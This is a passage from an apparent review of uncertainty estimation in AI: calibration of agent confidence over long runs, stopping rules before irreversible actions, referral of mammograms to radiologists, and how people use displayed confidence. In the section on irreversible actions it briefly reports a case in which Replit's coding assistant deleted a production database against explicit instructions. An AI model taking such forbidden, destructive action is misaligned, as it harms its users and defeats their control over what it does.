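$$P(\text{both right}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example this is $0.81 + 0.09\rho$. Calibrating each step determines the success rates but not $\rho$, so even perfectly calibrated steps do not give a calibrated estimate for the run. The range of possible success rates for the run widens quickly as steps are added. If each of twenty steps is right 90% of the time, the whole run could succeed anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time, or 12% if the steps are independent.

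An exact product does exist if no later step can repair an earlier error. It multiplies the probability that each step is right *given that every earlier step was right*:

$$P(\text{run succeeds}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1)$$

where $Y_t$ is 1 if step $t$ is right. The formula shows how demanding long tasks are. For a 50-step run to succeed 95% of the time, these probabilities must average about 99.9%. An agent cannot simply report them, however, because it may not know whether its earlier steps were right. Many agents can also retry a failed step, in which case one wrong step need not ruin the run.

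Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. They counted a step as right if it did not move the agent further from the goal, which the simulator can calculate. For one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave an estimate that 49% of runs would have no error in those steps. The actual share was 62%, because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

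Overconfidence in each step can push the estimate the other way, and more strongly. In a separate test on chains of four questions, the calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for the stated confidence in single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the four confidences. In the one condition where errors clearly coincided, compounded overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the link between errors. It is usually safer to estimate the chance that the whole run succeeds directly and test that estimate against finished runs.

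### When an agent's confidence becomes informative

A warning is most useful early in a run, before the agent has used up its budget or done any damage. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how early such a warning is possible. The researchers ran five openly available models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on three benchmarks whose questions require long web searches or expert knowledge. The agents could only search the web and read pages, and they stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at each step. The researchers also computed scores from token probabilities, then measured how well each signal predicted, at each point in the run, whether the final answer would be correct.

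At completion, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

Averaging uncertainty estimates over the whole run may lose useful information from the last step. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, averaged three kinds of estimate over whole customer-service conversations and got AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.69. The tasks and models also differed, so averaging may not explain the whole gap.

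Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which the agent drops one line of search and begins another. Low confidence in an abandoned line does little to predict whether the final answer is correct. A program that searched for phrases marking a change of approach found at least one switch in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, the English web-search benchmark, with an average of 8.5 per run. It missed about a quarter of the switches that human readers found, so the true number is probably higher. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it.

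This fits the explanation but does not prove it. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence. Confidence might become more informative for that reason alone. The researchers repeated the analysis within groups of equally difficult tasks, but doing so does not remove this effect.

Results from coding agents also support this. On TerminalBench 2.0, where agents type commands that change files and settings, confidence halfway through had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. The agents also switched paths much less often. Li and colleagues suggest that lasting changes make it harder to abandon an approach, so an early doubt is more likely to matter to the outcome.

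The stated confidences were badly calibrated, even at completion. Halfway through, they averaged 77%, while the success rate was 31%. At completion, the average had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate. Choosing a threshold therefore requires labelled runs. Flagging every run with a final confidence below 0.9 caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Halfway through, the same threshold flagged nearly every run, and 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

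Repeating the whole run took more compute and usually worked less well than using the final confidence from a single run. Li and colleagues compared that confidence with ten measures of agreement among eight runs, for two models. The single-run confidence was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones on both web-search benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, semantic entropy (the spread of answers grouped by meaning) did better, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.82 for the two models, against 0.76 and 0.74 for the single-run confidence.

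### Stated confidence against a step count

Simpler information may predict failure as well as an agent's confidence does, so an AUROC above 0.5 does not show that the confidence adds anything. Agents that are stuck tend to run until they reach their limit, so the number of steps taken so far helps predict failure. Lin and colleagues compared the agent's stated probability of success with a simple model that used only this number. They fitted the simple model on other runs but did not correct the agent's confidence in this way.

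The comparison covered two tasks, HotpotQA and ALFWorld. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article. Runs had at most six steps on HotpotQA and at most 50 on ALFWorld. The table gives results over all steps of all runs.

| Task and model | Success rate | Calibration error: stated | Calibration error: step count | AUROC: stated | AUROC: step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
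| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step count, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and stronger model, stated confidence did rank runs better than the step count (AUROC 0.495) but was much less well calibrated. On ALFWorld, the step count was clearly better in both ranking and calibration.

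In the ALFWorld comparison, the step count does well because the AUROC pools early and late steps, and late steps belong mostly to runs that fail. The step count cannot distinguish between runs at the same step, since it assigns them all the same probability. Pooling can also make stated confidence look worse than it is. If confidence rises as runs continue, the AUROC may fall below 0.5 even when confidence ranks the runs at each single step fairly well. The comparison shows that stated confidence can fail to beat a simple step count, but a team that needs a warning at a particular step should measure how well a method ranks the runs at that step.

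Overconfidence grew towards the end of runs with all four combinations of task and model. With Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the stated probability was 17 percentage points below the success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. These opposite errors partly cancel when averaged across steps. Recalibrating on all steps together reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

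Lin and colleagues also located the first wrong step in the ALFWorld runs. On average, it came about a third of the way through with Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through with Llama-3.1-8B. The agents' confidence in that step averaged about 85%. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later recovered, meaning that the remaining route to the goal became as short as it had been before the mistake. At most 10% of the recovered runs succeeded, because the time spent recovering had used up most of the budget.

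### Stopping before an irreversible action

Li and colleagues found that letting a web research agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence was low, gave higher accuracy than interrupting it to reconsider whenever its confidence dropped. This held for both models and all three benchmarks they tested, with a similar number of steps. The agents only read web pages, however, so a failed attempt had no effects to undo.

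Restarting an agent cannot undo an email it has sent or restore records it has deleted. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A confidence score that becomes reliable only at completion would have come too late. The better halfway signal on coding tasks does not solve this problem either. Its AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 means that when a failed run is compared with a successful one, the failed run has the higher confidence roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

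Because the confidence signal is stronger at completion, a team could end the first run before the irreversible action. For example, an agent that handles refunds could look up the order, calculate the amount and stop with a proposal. Its confidence would then apply to a finished proposal that nobody has acted on yet, and ordinary software could compare the amount with the original payment. None of these experiments tested this design, so a team would have to check on its own cases whether confidence in a proposal is as informative as confidence in a final answer.

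Under Chow's rule, the threshold depends on the cost of a mistake, so it should differ between actions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next action is wrong, and asking a person costs 5 units. The agent should go ahead and open a file if opening the wrong one costs 1 unit to correct, but it should ask before it sends a patient's record to an outside address if a mistake there costs 1,000. The probability of failure alone does not settle whether to intervene, so Lin and colleagues define the value of an intervention $i$, given the history $h_t$ of the run so far, as a difference in expected utility $U$:

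$$A_i(h_t) = E[U \mid \text{intervene}, h_t] - E[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t]$$

If $U$ leaves out the losses caused by intervening, the gain must exceed those losses for the intervention to be worthwhile. A run that is almost certain to fail may not be worth interrupting if nothing can save it and its failure is harmless, but pausing a run that will probably succeed may be worthwhile if its next action could do serious harm.

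The test data should come from the point at which the stopping rule will operate. A threshold fitted on all steps together would not correct for the late overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found, and irreversible actions such as payments often come late. A team can record the agent's confidence just before each such action in a simulated environment, then let the run continue and see how it ends. The stopping rule should stay off during this test, because if it interrupts a run, the team can't learn whether the action would have been wrong.

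Confidence alone should not authorise the most harmful actions. In ALFWorld, average confidence at the first wrong step was about 85%, so a threshold of 80% would have let many of those errors through. Permissions that prevent the agent from deleting a database, and a rule that a human must sign for payments above a set amount, work even when the agent is confidently wrong.

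## What happens when people receive uncertainty estimates

Software can use an uncertainty estimate to select which cases to refer to a person, or it can display the estimate for the person to interpret. Breast screening is a good setting for testing referral because most mammograms (breast X-rays) show no cancer and, in Germany and the UK, two radiologists read each one.

### Referral in breast screening

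*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated referral on past mammograms from the German screening programme. A neural network scored each examination from 0 to 1 for suspicion of cancer. The software classified examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. For those in between, the simulation used the radiologist's original decision.

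The network alone found 84.6% of the cancers, fewer than the average radiologist's 87.2%, and raised more false alarms. Referral did better than either because the network was more accurate on the cases it was confident about, with an AUROC of 0.982 on those and 0.951 overall. The gains depended on the thresholds. One setting cleared 74% of examinations automatically and found about as many cancers as a radiologist, with fewer false alarms. Another cleared 45% and found 93.3% of the cancers, with more false alarms.

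Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built the clinicians' accuracy into the referral rule. Their system, CoDoC, learns from past cases with a known AI score, clinicians' decision and true diagnosis. For each score $z$, let $h_1(z)$ be how often patients with the disease have that score and get a correct decision from the clinicians, and let $a_1(z)$ be how often they have that score and get a correct decision from the AI. Let $h_0(z)$ and $a_0(z)$ be the same quantities for patients without the disease. CoDoC refers a case when

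$$\lambda\,[h_1(z) - a_1(z)] + (1-\lambda)\,[h_0(z) - a_0(z)] > 0$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on finding disease relative to avoiding false alarms. Under this rule, a doubtful case stays with the AI if clinicians do even worse on cases with that score. The rule needs only the score, so a hospital can add it to a product whose inner workings it cannot see.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) observed a version of the German approach in use at 12 screening sites. The software tagged clearly normal examinations in the radiologist's worklist. It showed an alert on highly suspicious examinations only if the radiologist had first judged them normal. It gave no prediction on the rest. Radiologists still read every examination and made every decision.

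| | Leibig and colleagues | Dvijotham and colleagues (UK data) | Eisemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Simulated from past data | Simulated from past data | Observed in use, not randomised |
| Compared with | One radiologist | Two radiologists, and a third opinion where needed | Two radiologists without AI |
| Cases | 82,851 examinations | 25,856 women | 461,818 women |
| Answer rate | At least 63% | About two thirds | Zero, though 59% of examinations in the AI group had a "normal" tag |
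| Cancers found | 89.8% instead of 87.2% | 68.3% instead of 67.6% | 6.7 per 1,000 women instead of 5.7 |
| False alarms | 5.7% of women without cancer instead of 6.6% | 3.1% instead of 3.9% | 37.4 women recalled per 1,000 instead of 38.3 |
| Workload | At least 63% fewer examinations for that radiologist | 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1 | No measured comparison |

The answer rate for CoDoC is estimated from the drop in readings. The shares of cancers found in the two simulations are not comparable. Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that screening had detected, while Dvijotham and colleagues counted every cancer confirmed within 39 months, including those the radiologists had missed.

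Dvijotham and colleagues also tested referral to a single radiologist, who would read only 15% of the cases. This found 64.4% of the 414 cancers in the test, about 13 fewer than the 67.6% found by the usual double reading, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. They describe it as more accurate than double reading. In their statistical test, they counted a loss of up to 5 percentage points as "non-inferior", which is a generous allowance for missed cancers.

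Both simulations leave out how radiologists react to the software. Leibig and colleagues assumed that the radiologist would accept every confident prediction, even a wrong one. The study by Eisemann and colleagues is valuable because its radiologists could disagree with the software, and often did. They saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

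The main weakness of this study is that radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination. Some used it for the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put easier cases in the AI group. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to cases that were about equally likely to end up in either group. They then ran the same analysis on a placebo, which should have shown no difference in cancer detection. The difference was 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This result is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough that bias could still explain part of the 17.6% increase in detection.

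The benefit of the extra detection to patients is also unclear. Of the additional cancers found, one per 1,000 women, about 60% were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, 0.4 per 1,000 women, could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to show whether fewer cancers appear between screening rounds. Employees of Vara, the company that sells the system, took part in both German studies.

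Eisemann and colleagues cite MASAI, a randomised trial of a related design in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Detection also rose in that trial, by 20% (confidence interval about 0% to 50%), but the share of women recalled increased from 2.0% to 2.2%.

### The examinations that nobody would read

Eisemann and colleagues simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

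If radiologists in the AI group had not read the tagged examinations, the programme would have missed 20 cancers that they found despite the tag. To find them, they recalled 1,905 women, about 95 for each cancer, compared with about 7 for each cancer across the whole AI group. Whether reading the tagged examinations is worthwhile depends on how a programme weighs a missed cancer against the radiologists' time and the cost and anxiety of 95 recalls.

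It is harder to establish how much time the tags saved. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. But the researchers could not time readings in the control group, and a clearly normal mammogram may take less time to read even without a tag.

### When referral stops helping

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. The 200 cases with the highest uncertainty contain 60 of the errors, so the AI is right on 70% of those cases and 95% of the other 800. The hospital refers the 200 uncertain cases to a reader, who decides them without help from the AI. The total is then 40 errors from the AI plus any the reader makes.

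| Reader's accuracy on the referred cases | Reader's errors | Total errors | Change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 50 | 50 fewer |
| 85% | 30 | 70 | 30 fewer |
| 75% | 50 | 90 | 10 fewer |
| 70% | 60 | 100 | none |
| 60% | 80 | 120 | 20 more |

Referral reduces errors only if the reader is more accurate than the AI on the referred cases. The reader must be somewhat more accurate still for referral to be worth their time. With the costs from the earlier drug-dose example, 100 units per error and 5 per check, checking 200 cases costs as much as 10 errors, so the reader must be right on more than 75% of them to justify the checks.

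The reader's accuracy on all cases is a poor guide to their accuracy on the referred cases, because people often struggle with the same cases as the AI, as the physicians in the lung-failure study did. A hospital should therefore measure its readers' accuracy on the cases it plans to refer.

Dvijotham and colleagues found that referral did not always help. They tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, half for training and half for testing. For three systems, CoDoC cleared 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis and found about as many of those with it, while referring roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The other two systems were already much more accurate than the radiologists, and CoDoC did not significantly improve on them.

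The researchers then checked whether a better referral rule could have helped. They trained a rule with up to ten separate score ranges directly on the test cases, which gave it every possible advantage. For the two strongest systems, the result was still close to that of the AI alone. A team can run this check on its own records before paying for referrals. If even a rule fitted to the answers does not help, no rule based on the same confidence scores will.

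Referring too many cases can also undo the benefit. Suppose the hospital in the example refers another 300 cases, of which the AI would have got 25 wrong. A reader who is right 85% of the time would get 45 of them wrong. Total errors would rise from 70 to 90, and the reader's workload would more than double. The reader might do better on these easier cases, but might do worse under the heavier workload.

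Even a perfect reader could not correct the 40 errors that the AI made with confidence, because those cases were not referred. If the uncertainty estimate did not separate errors from correct outputs, the 200 referred cases would contain only 20 errors on average, and the other 80 would stay among the cases that the AI kept. A reader with 85% accuracy would make 30 errors on the referred cases, bringing the total to 110, compared with 100 without referral.

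### What people do with prediction sets

Displaying an estimate helps if people rely on the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of one kind of display with 450 people recruited online. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what type of thing a name in a sentence refers to.

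A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw the model's three most likely answers, and the rest saw a conformal prediction set, which was shorter when the model was more certain. The researchers adjusted the sets so that both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and told participants that rate. Neither list showed the model's probabilities or how it ranked the answers.

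People were more accurate with prediction sets than with three fixed answers on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with three answers. The advantage could come from the information about uncertainty or simply from shorter lists, since the sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers. A follow-up experiment suggests that length matters. On the emotion task, a less efficient procedure raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

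Prediction sets take time to read, and they did not reliably make people faster. People with sets were significantly faster than people without help on the name task, but not on the other two tasks. On the emotion task, people without help had the fastest average time.

The sets also did not generally make people more accurate than the model. On the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people with its help. The model was also more accurate on the name task, but people were more accurate on the photographs. When the model was poor at recognising a kind of object, such as batteries or blankets, its help tended to make people less accurate than they were alone.

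Participants chose an answer from the prediction set about as often as the set was supposed to contain the right one. On the photographs, for instance, they did so 95% of the time, and the stated coverage was 94%. This shows that their overall trust was about right, but not that they rejected the sets that lacked the right answer, because someone who rejected 5% of sets at random would produce the same figure.

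The cases that were difficult for the model were also difficult for the unaided participants, and the sets helped most when they contained a single answer. People therefore gained least on the uncertain cases, which are the ones a referral system would send them. The participants were not experts, and they saw the correct answer after each case, which a radiologist rarely does. The trial also did not compare the sets with a single answer and a confidence score. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* notes that it remains unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty.

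### Confidence scores and verbal hedges

Studies of clinicians who see scores are smaller, and their results are mixed. In *Deep-learning tool for early identification of non-traumatic intracranial hemorrhage etiology*, clinicians looked for the cause of bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Their accuracy rose from 72.5% to 80.3% when they could see an algorithm's probability for each cause. The study compared this with using no AI at all, so the gain may come from the algorithm's suggestions rather than the uncertainty that the probabilities convey. With the algorithm, clinicians recognised more of the bleeds caused by high blood pressure (93%, up from 80%) but fewer of those caused by cavernous malformations, which are clusters of abnormal blood vessels (46%, down from 66%).

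Experts can accept a model's wrong answers even when they see its uncertainty scores. In a study reported in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells while seeing a model's prediction and uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those wrong predictions had misleadingly low uncertainty scores. This result does not show whether the experts would have agreed more often without the scores.

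People may give an AI's confidence little weight. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions together with AI systems and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict when they switched answers. The quality of the AI's explanations affected how much its confidence mattered. The paper also cites earlier work in which adding confidence scores to AI help improved medical diagnosis, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the display.

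A reliability figure for the whole system also has limited influence. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that an AI had been correct about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. If the test questions were typical, they could have scored about 76% by always accepting its answer. After they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was about the same (48.8%), but they were more confident.

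Language models can also express uncertainty in words, such as "I'm not sure, but". *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which such hedges made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. Hedges have this effect when they lower trust in right and wrong answers alike. If an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions and its hedges lead people to reject 10 answers at random, they will on average reject 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones.

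The same review describes two other results that help explain why displaying confidence helps less than expected. In one experiment, confidence information did not improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. In another, people's acceptance of the AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on its stated confidence. Users may therefore learn more from a few practice cases with known answers, including some that the AI got wrong with high confidence, than from a displayed percentage.

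### Showing the estimate or using it behind the scenes

The argument for showing uncertainty is strongest when the person knows something the model does not. A doctor who has examined the patient may be able to rule out two of the three conditions in a prediction set, whereas a hidden referral rule would discard the set. Seeing the set also lets the doctor adapt the decision to the patient, for example by ordering another test when a wrong diagnosis would be especially harmful.

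Routing cases behind the scenes does not depend on people interpreting a number correctly. A reader who receives a referred case without the AI's answer also can't be swayed by it. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* makes this point in defence of a system that divides liver scans between a model and a radiologist, and reports 73.7% to 92.0% fewer assessments by the radiologist. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, showing clinicians the AI's advice only when its confidence is high, because they have to verify every suggestion and a wrong one may bias them. Clinicians would then see fewer poor suggestions, but the errors they still saw would all come with high confidence.

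The alerts in the German screening study combined the two approaches. The software hid its score until the radiologist had made a decision, then showed an alert only if the score strongly conflicted with that decision. The radiologist's first judgement was therefore independent of the alert, and no one had to interpret a probability. However, the "normal" tags were visible from the start and may have made radiologists less careful with those examinations. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that this bias may have helped reduce unnecessary recalls.

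On current evidence, routing cases to readers is a better default than displaying the uncertainty score when there are many similar cases and readers have proved more accurate than the AI on the cases they would receive. Displaying the score needs its own trial with the intended users, because even a well-calibrated score can leave their decisions unchanged. The trial should measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones separately, since the overall acceptance rate can hide a failure to tell them apart.

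With routing, unlike with a display, nobody sees the cases the AI handles alone. A hospital can have readers check a random sample of them, but the sample will miss most rare errors. In the German study, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations tagged as normal, or about 1 in 5,800. A sample of 1,000 such examinations would probably contain no cancers, so a screening programme would also have to trace cancers diagnosed later back to examinations the software had cleared.

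## How far uncertainty estimates are used, reported and required

How widely uncertainty estimates are used depends on whether one counts published methods, studies that report estimates, products that include them or decisions they affect. Medicine has several reviews of published methods and some counts of what studies report. Nobody seems to have counted the products that show an uncertainty estimate for each case, or the hospitals that act on such estimates.

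### Published methods in medicine

*Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) searched for articles with "deep learning" and either "confidence", "uncertainty" or "conformal prediction" in the title or abstract. Of the 30 studies included, 24 dealt with medical images. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) searched for peer-reviewed work from 2016 to 2021. *Artificial Intelligence Uncertainty Quantification in Radiotherapy Applications* (Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues, 2024) used a much broader search on a narrower subject.

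| Subject of the review | Databases searched | Records found | Studies included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning in healthcare | 3 | 37 | 30 |
| Medical image classification | 4 | 320 | 22 |
| Radiotherapy | 7 | 8,980 | 56 |

These totals depend heavily on how the reviewers searched. The review of all healthcare found fewer studies than the one of radiotherapy alone. Wahid and colleagues also found that only six of their 56 studies appeared in any of five earlier reviews of medical uncertainty estimation. Some of the others were too recent to be included, but the earlier reviewers must have missed many of the rest.

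The three reviews include only studies that attempt uncertainty estimation, so they cannot show how common it is. The same is true of the 2025 survey by Lechuga López and colleagues, which draws on leading AI conferences and medical journals since 2020. Lechuga López and colleagues judge that clinical deployment "remains limited" but do not count deployments.

Published work concentrates on a few problems and methods. Half of the radiotherapy studies covered contouring, in which software outlines tumours and organs on a scan. Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method in radiotherapy and appears in 16 of the 22 classification studies. In the *probly* benchmark described earlier, it did little or no better than an ordinary network.

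The tests were often too small to support a strict decision rule. The median radiotherapy study tested on 25 patients. If each patient counts as one case, a system that made no errors on 25 patients could still have an error rate of about 11%. Only 7% of the studies tested on more than one outside dataset.

Many studies also tested only discrimination, although a threshold needs calibration too. Of the 22 classification studies, six list a measure or plot of calibration. A more common test was to discard the most uncertain cases and see whether accuracy rose on the rest, which tests only discrimination.

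### What studies report

A review can measure how often studies report uncertainty only if it selects studies regardless of whether they mention it. Four reviews of medical prediction models did this and recorded how many studies reported calibration: *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions*, *Before Sepsis Strikes*, *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* (on kidney transplants), and *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults*.

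| What the models predict | Studies or reports | Calibration reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 60 | 4 (includes any mention of uncertainty) | 7% |
| Sepsis after abdominal surgery | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| Outcome of a kidney transplant | 156 | 70 | 45% |
| Frailty in people with diabetes | 24 | 20 | 83% |

The shares vary too much for one figure to describe medical AI. The type of model may matter, since 22 of the 32 frailty models were logistic regressions, a classical statistical method, while the review of drug interactions covered graph-based machine learning. Reporting quality also varies. Only 11 of the 156 kidney reports gave a calibration slope or intercept, from which a reader could see in which direction the probabilities were off and by how much.

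Good calibration on a study's patients also does not show whether a new patient is unlike any of them. Methods that try to detect such patients were even rarer. In the review of drug interactions, one study in 60 used an ensemble to estimate uncertainty.

Studies may instead report uncertainty about their average results, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty about single outputs. A reported accuracy of 85%, give or take 3 points, does not help a radiologist guess which scans the model got wrong. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing, and found that more than half did not give even a standard deviation, confidence interval or similar figure for their performance results. Among those that did, 12% of the classification papers and 1% of the segmentation papers gave confidence intervals.

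Researchers have complained about missing uncertainty estimates for several years. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) examined four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016. None of the models could abstain when uncertain, and none of the papers describing them reported calibration. The later reviews cover different kinds of model, so they cannot show whether reporting has improved.

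### What products show

By 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. No published audit appears to cover how many of them show users an uncertainty estimate for each case. Existing audits cover other information in the public summaries that accompany FDA decisions.

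*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 24.0% gave sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the device detects), 22.0% gave specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and 6.2% gave an AUROC. The researchers also looked for calibration, but their main results don't report how many summaries included it. Fewer than half of the summaries stated the sample size. The median among those that did was 300, which is too few to rule out an error rate of almost 1% even if the device made no errors in the test.

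These figures cover only publicly available information. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more, and a device may display a probability that is not in its summary.

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for six kinds of evidence, including robustness. An uncertainty estimate counted as evidence of robustness, but so did a stress test or a check on noisy images. They found such evidence in 299 summaries, or 27% of the total. They report the share as 57.6% because they excluded 586 summaries in which they found no relevant evidence. If those exclusions were correct, at most 27% of the summaries mentioned uncertainty estimation. The true share is probably much lower, because most of the robustness evidence concerned whether a device gave the same result when a test was repeated.

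Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA cleared 104 AI products that help clinicians find or diagnose disease in medical images. Yes-or-no outputs were by far the most common kind. Triage tools, which flag suspicious cases so that a doctor reads them sooner, made up 59% of the products, and their main output is whether a case is flagged. Some other products gave a score, for example from 1 to 10, but such a score is not necessarily a calibrated probability.

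Software that gives a yes-or-no output usually computes a probability first. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) observes that deployed classifiers often discard that probability. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, use an invented patient with chest pain to show how much this can matter. The last column gives how many of 1,000 such patients would die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days.

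| Possible cause | Model's probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest with this cause | Events per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroesophageal disease, such as reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 20 |

The total is about 56 events per 1,000 patients, or a risk of 5.6%. A product that reported only the most likely cause would output "gastroesophageal disease", and the next program might then look up the risk for that disease, which is 0.1%. An insurer whose rules depend on the diagnosis code could also refuse to pay for a scan because of that diagnosis.

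When diagnostic errors differ greatly in their consequences, a product needs to report the probabilities of the dangerous alternatives as well as its confidence in the top diagnosis. Humpherys and Jones compare two cases in which the model gives a probability of 70% to the leading diagnosis, which has a risk of 1%. If the remaining 30% falls on a condition with a risk of 2%, the overall risk is 1.3%. If it falls on a condition with a risk of 90%, the overall risk is 27.7%.

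The calculation depends on the model's probabilities being correct. It also assumes that the risk for each diagnosis applies to the patient, which may be false for someone unusually frail. Humpherys and Jones show that if this assumption fails, the weighted average can be further from the true risk than the risk for the most likely diagnosis alone.

A hospital whose product gives only labels can still get a better risk estimate than the 0.1% by looking up what happened to its own patients after the software labelled them "reflux". Some of them will have had a heart attack that the software missed, so the risk in this group will be higher than among people who really have reflux. But the estimate is the same for every patient with the label, so the hospital cannot use it to identify the dangerous cases.

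Another option is a separate monitor. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes one that uses several models to indicate how far doctors can trust, for each scan, a product that looks for bleeding in the brain. It also notes that few guidelines exist on how to tell doctors about a model's uncertainty.

### What happens in practice

There is even less evidence on how often these estimates affect decisions. The German breast-screening study described earlier shows that confidence-based sorting can work on a large scale, but it covers only one product in one programme. In radiotherapy, Wahid and colleagues report that relatively few AI tools of any kind are in routine use, so there may be no product in which to use even a well-tested uncertainty estimate.

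Clinicians may not use an uncertainty estimate even when it is displayed. Finding out would require recording whether they treat uncertain cases differently, for example by ordering another test. Trials rarely record this. Only six of the 691 device summaries described a randomised trial, and three reported any outcome for patients.

### What language-model products expose

Some specialised language models now attach a confidence score to their answers. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that drafts radiology reports. The model's developer says that generative models have no built-in confidence signal, and that this is a real barrier to using them where a reader must review every answer. The developer therefore combines three internal signals, measured at the last token of the answer, into one uncertainty value. A further step can lower the resulting confidence but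 never raise it.

The report presents this feature as exploratory. A correction that only lowers confidence can reduce overconfidence but not underconfidence. A hospital would still have to test the confidence estimates on its own labelled reports.

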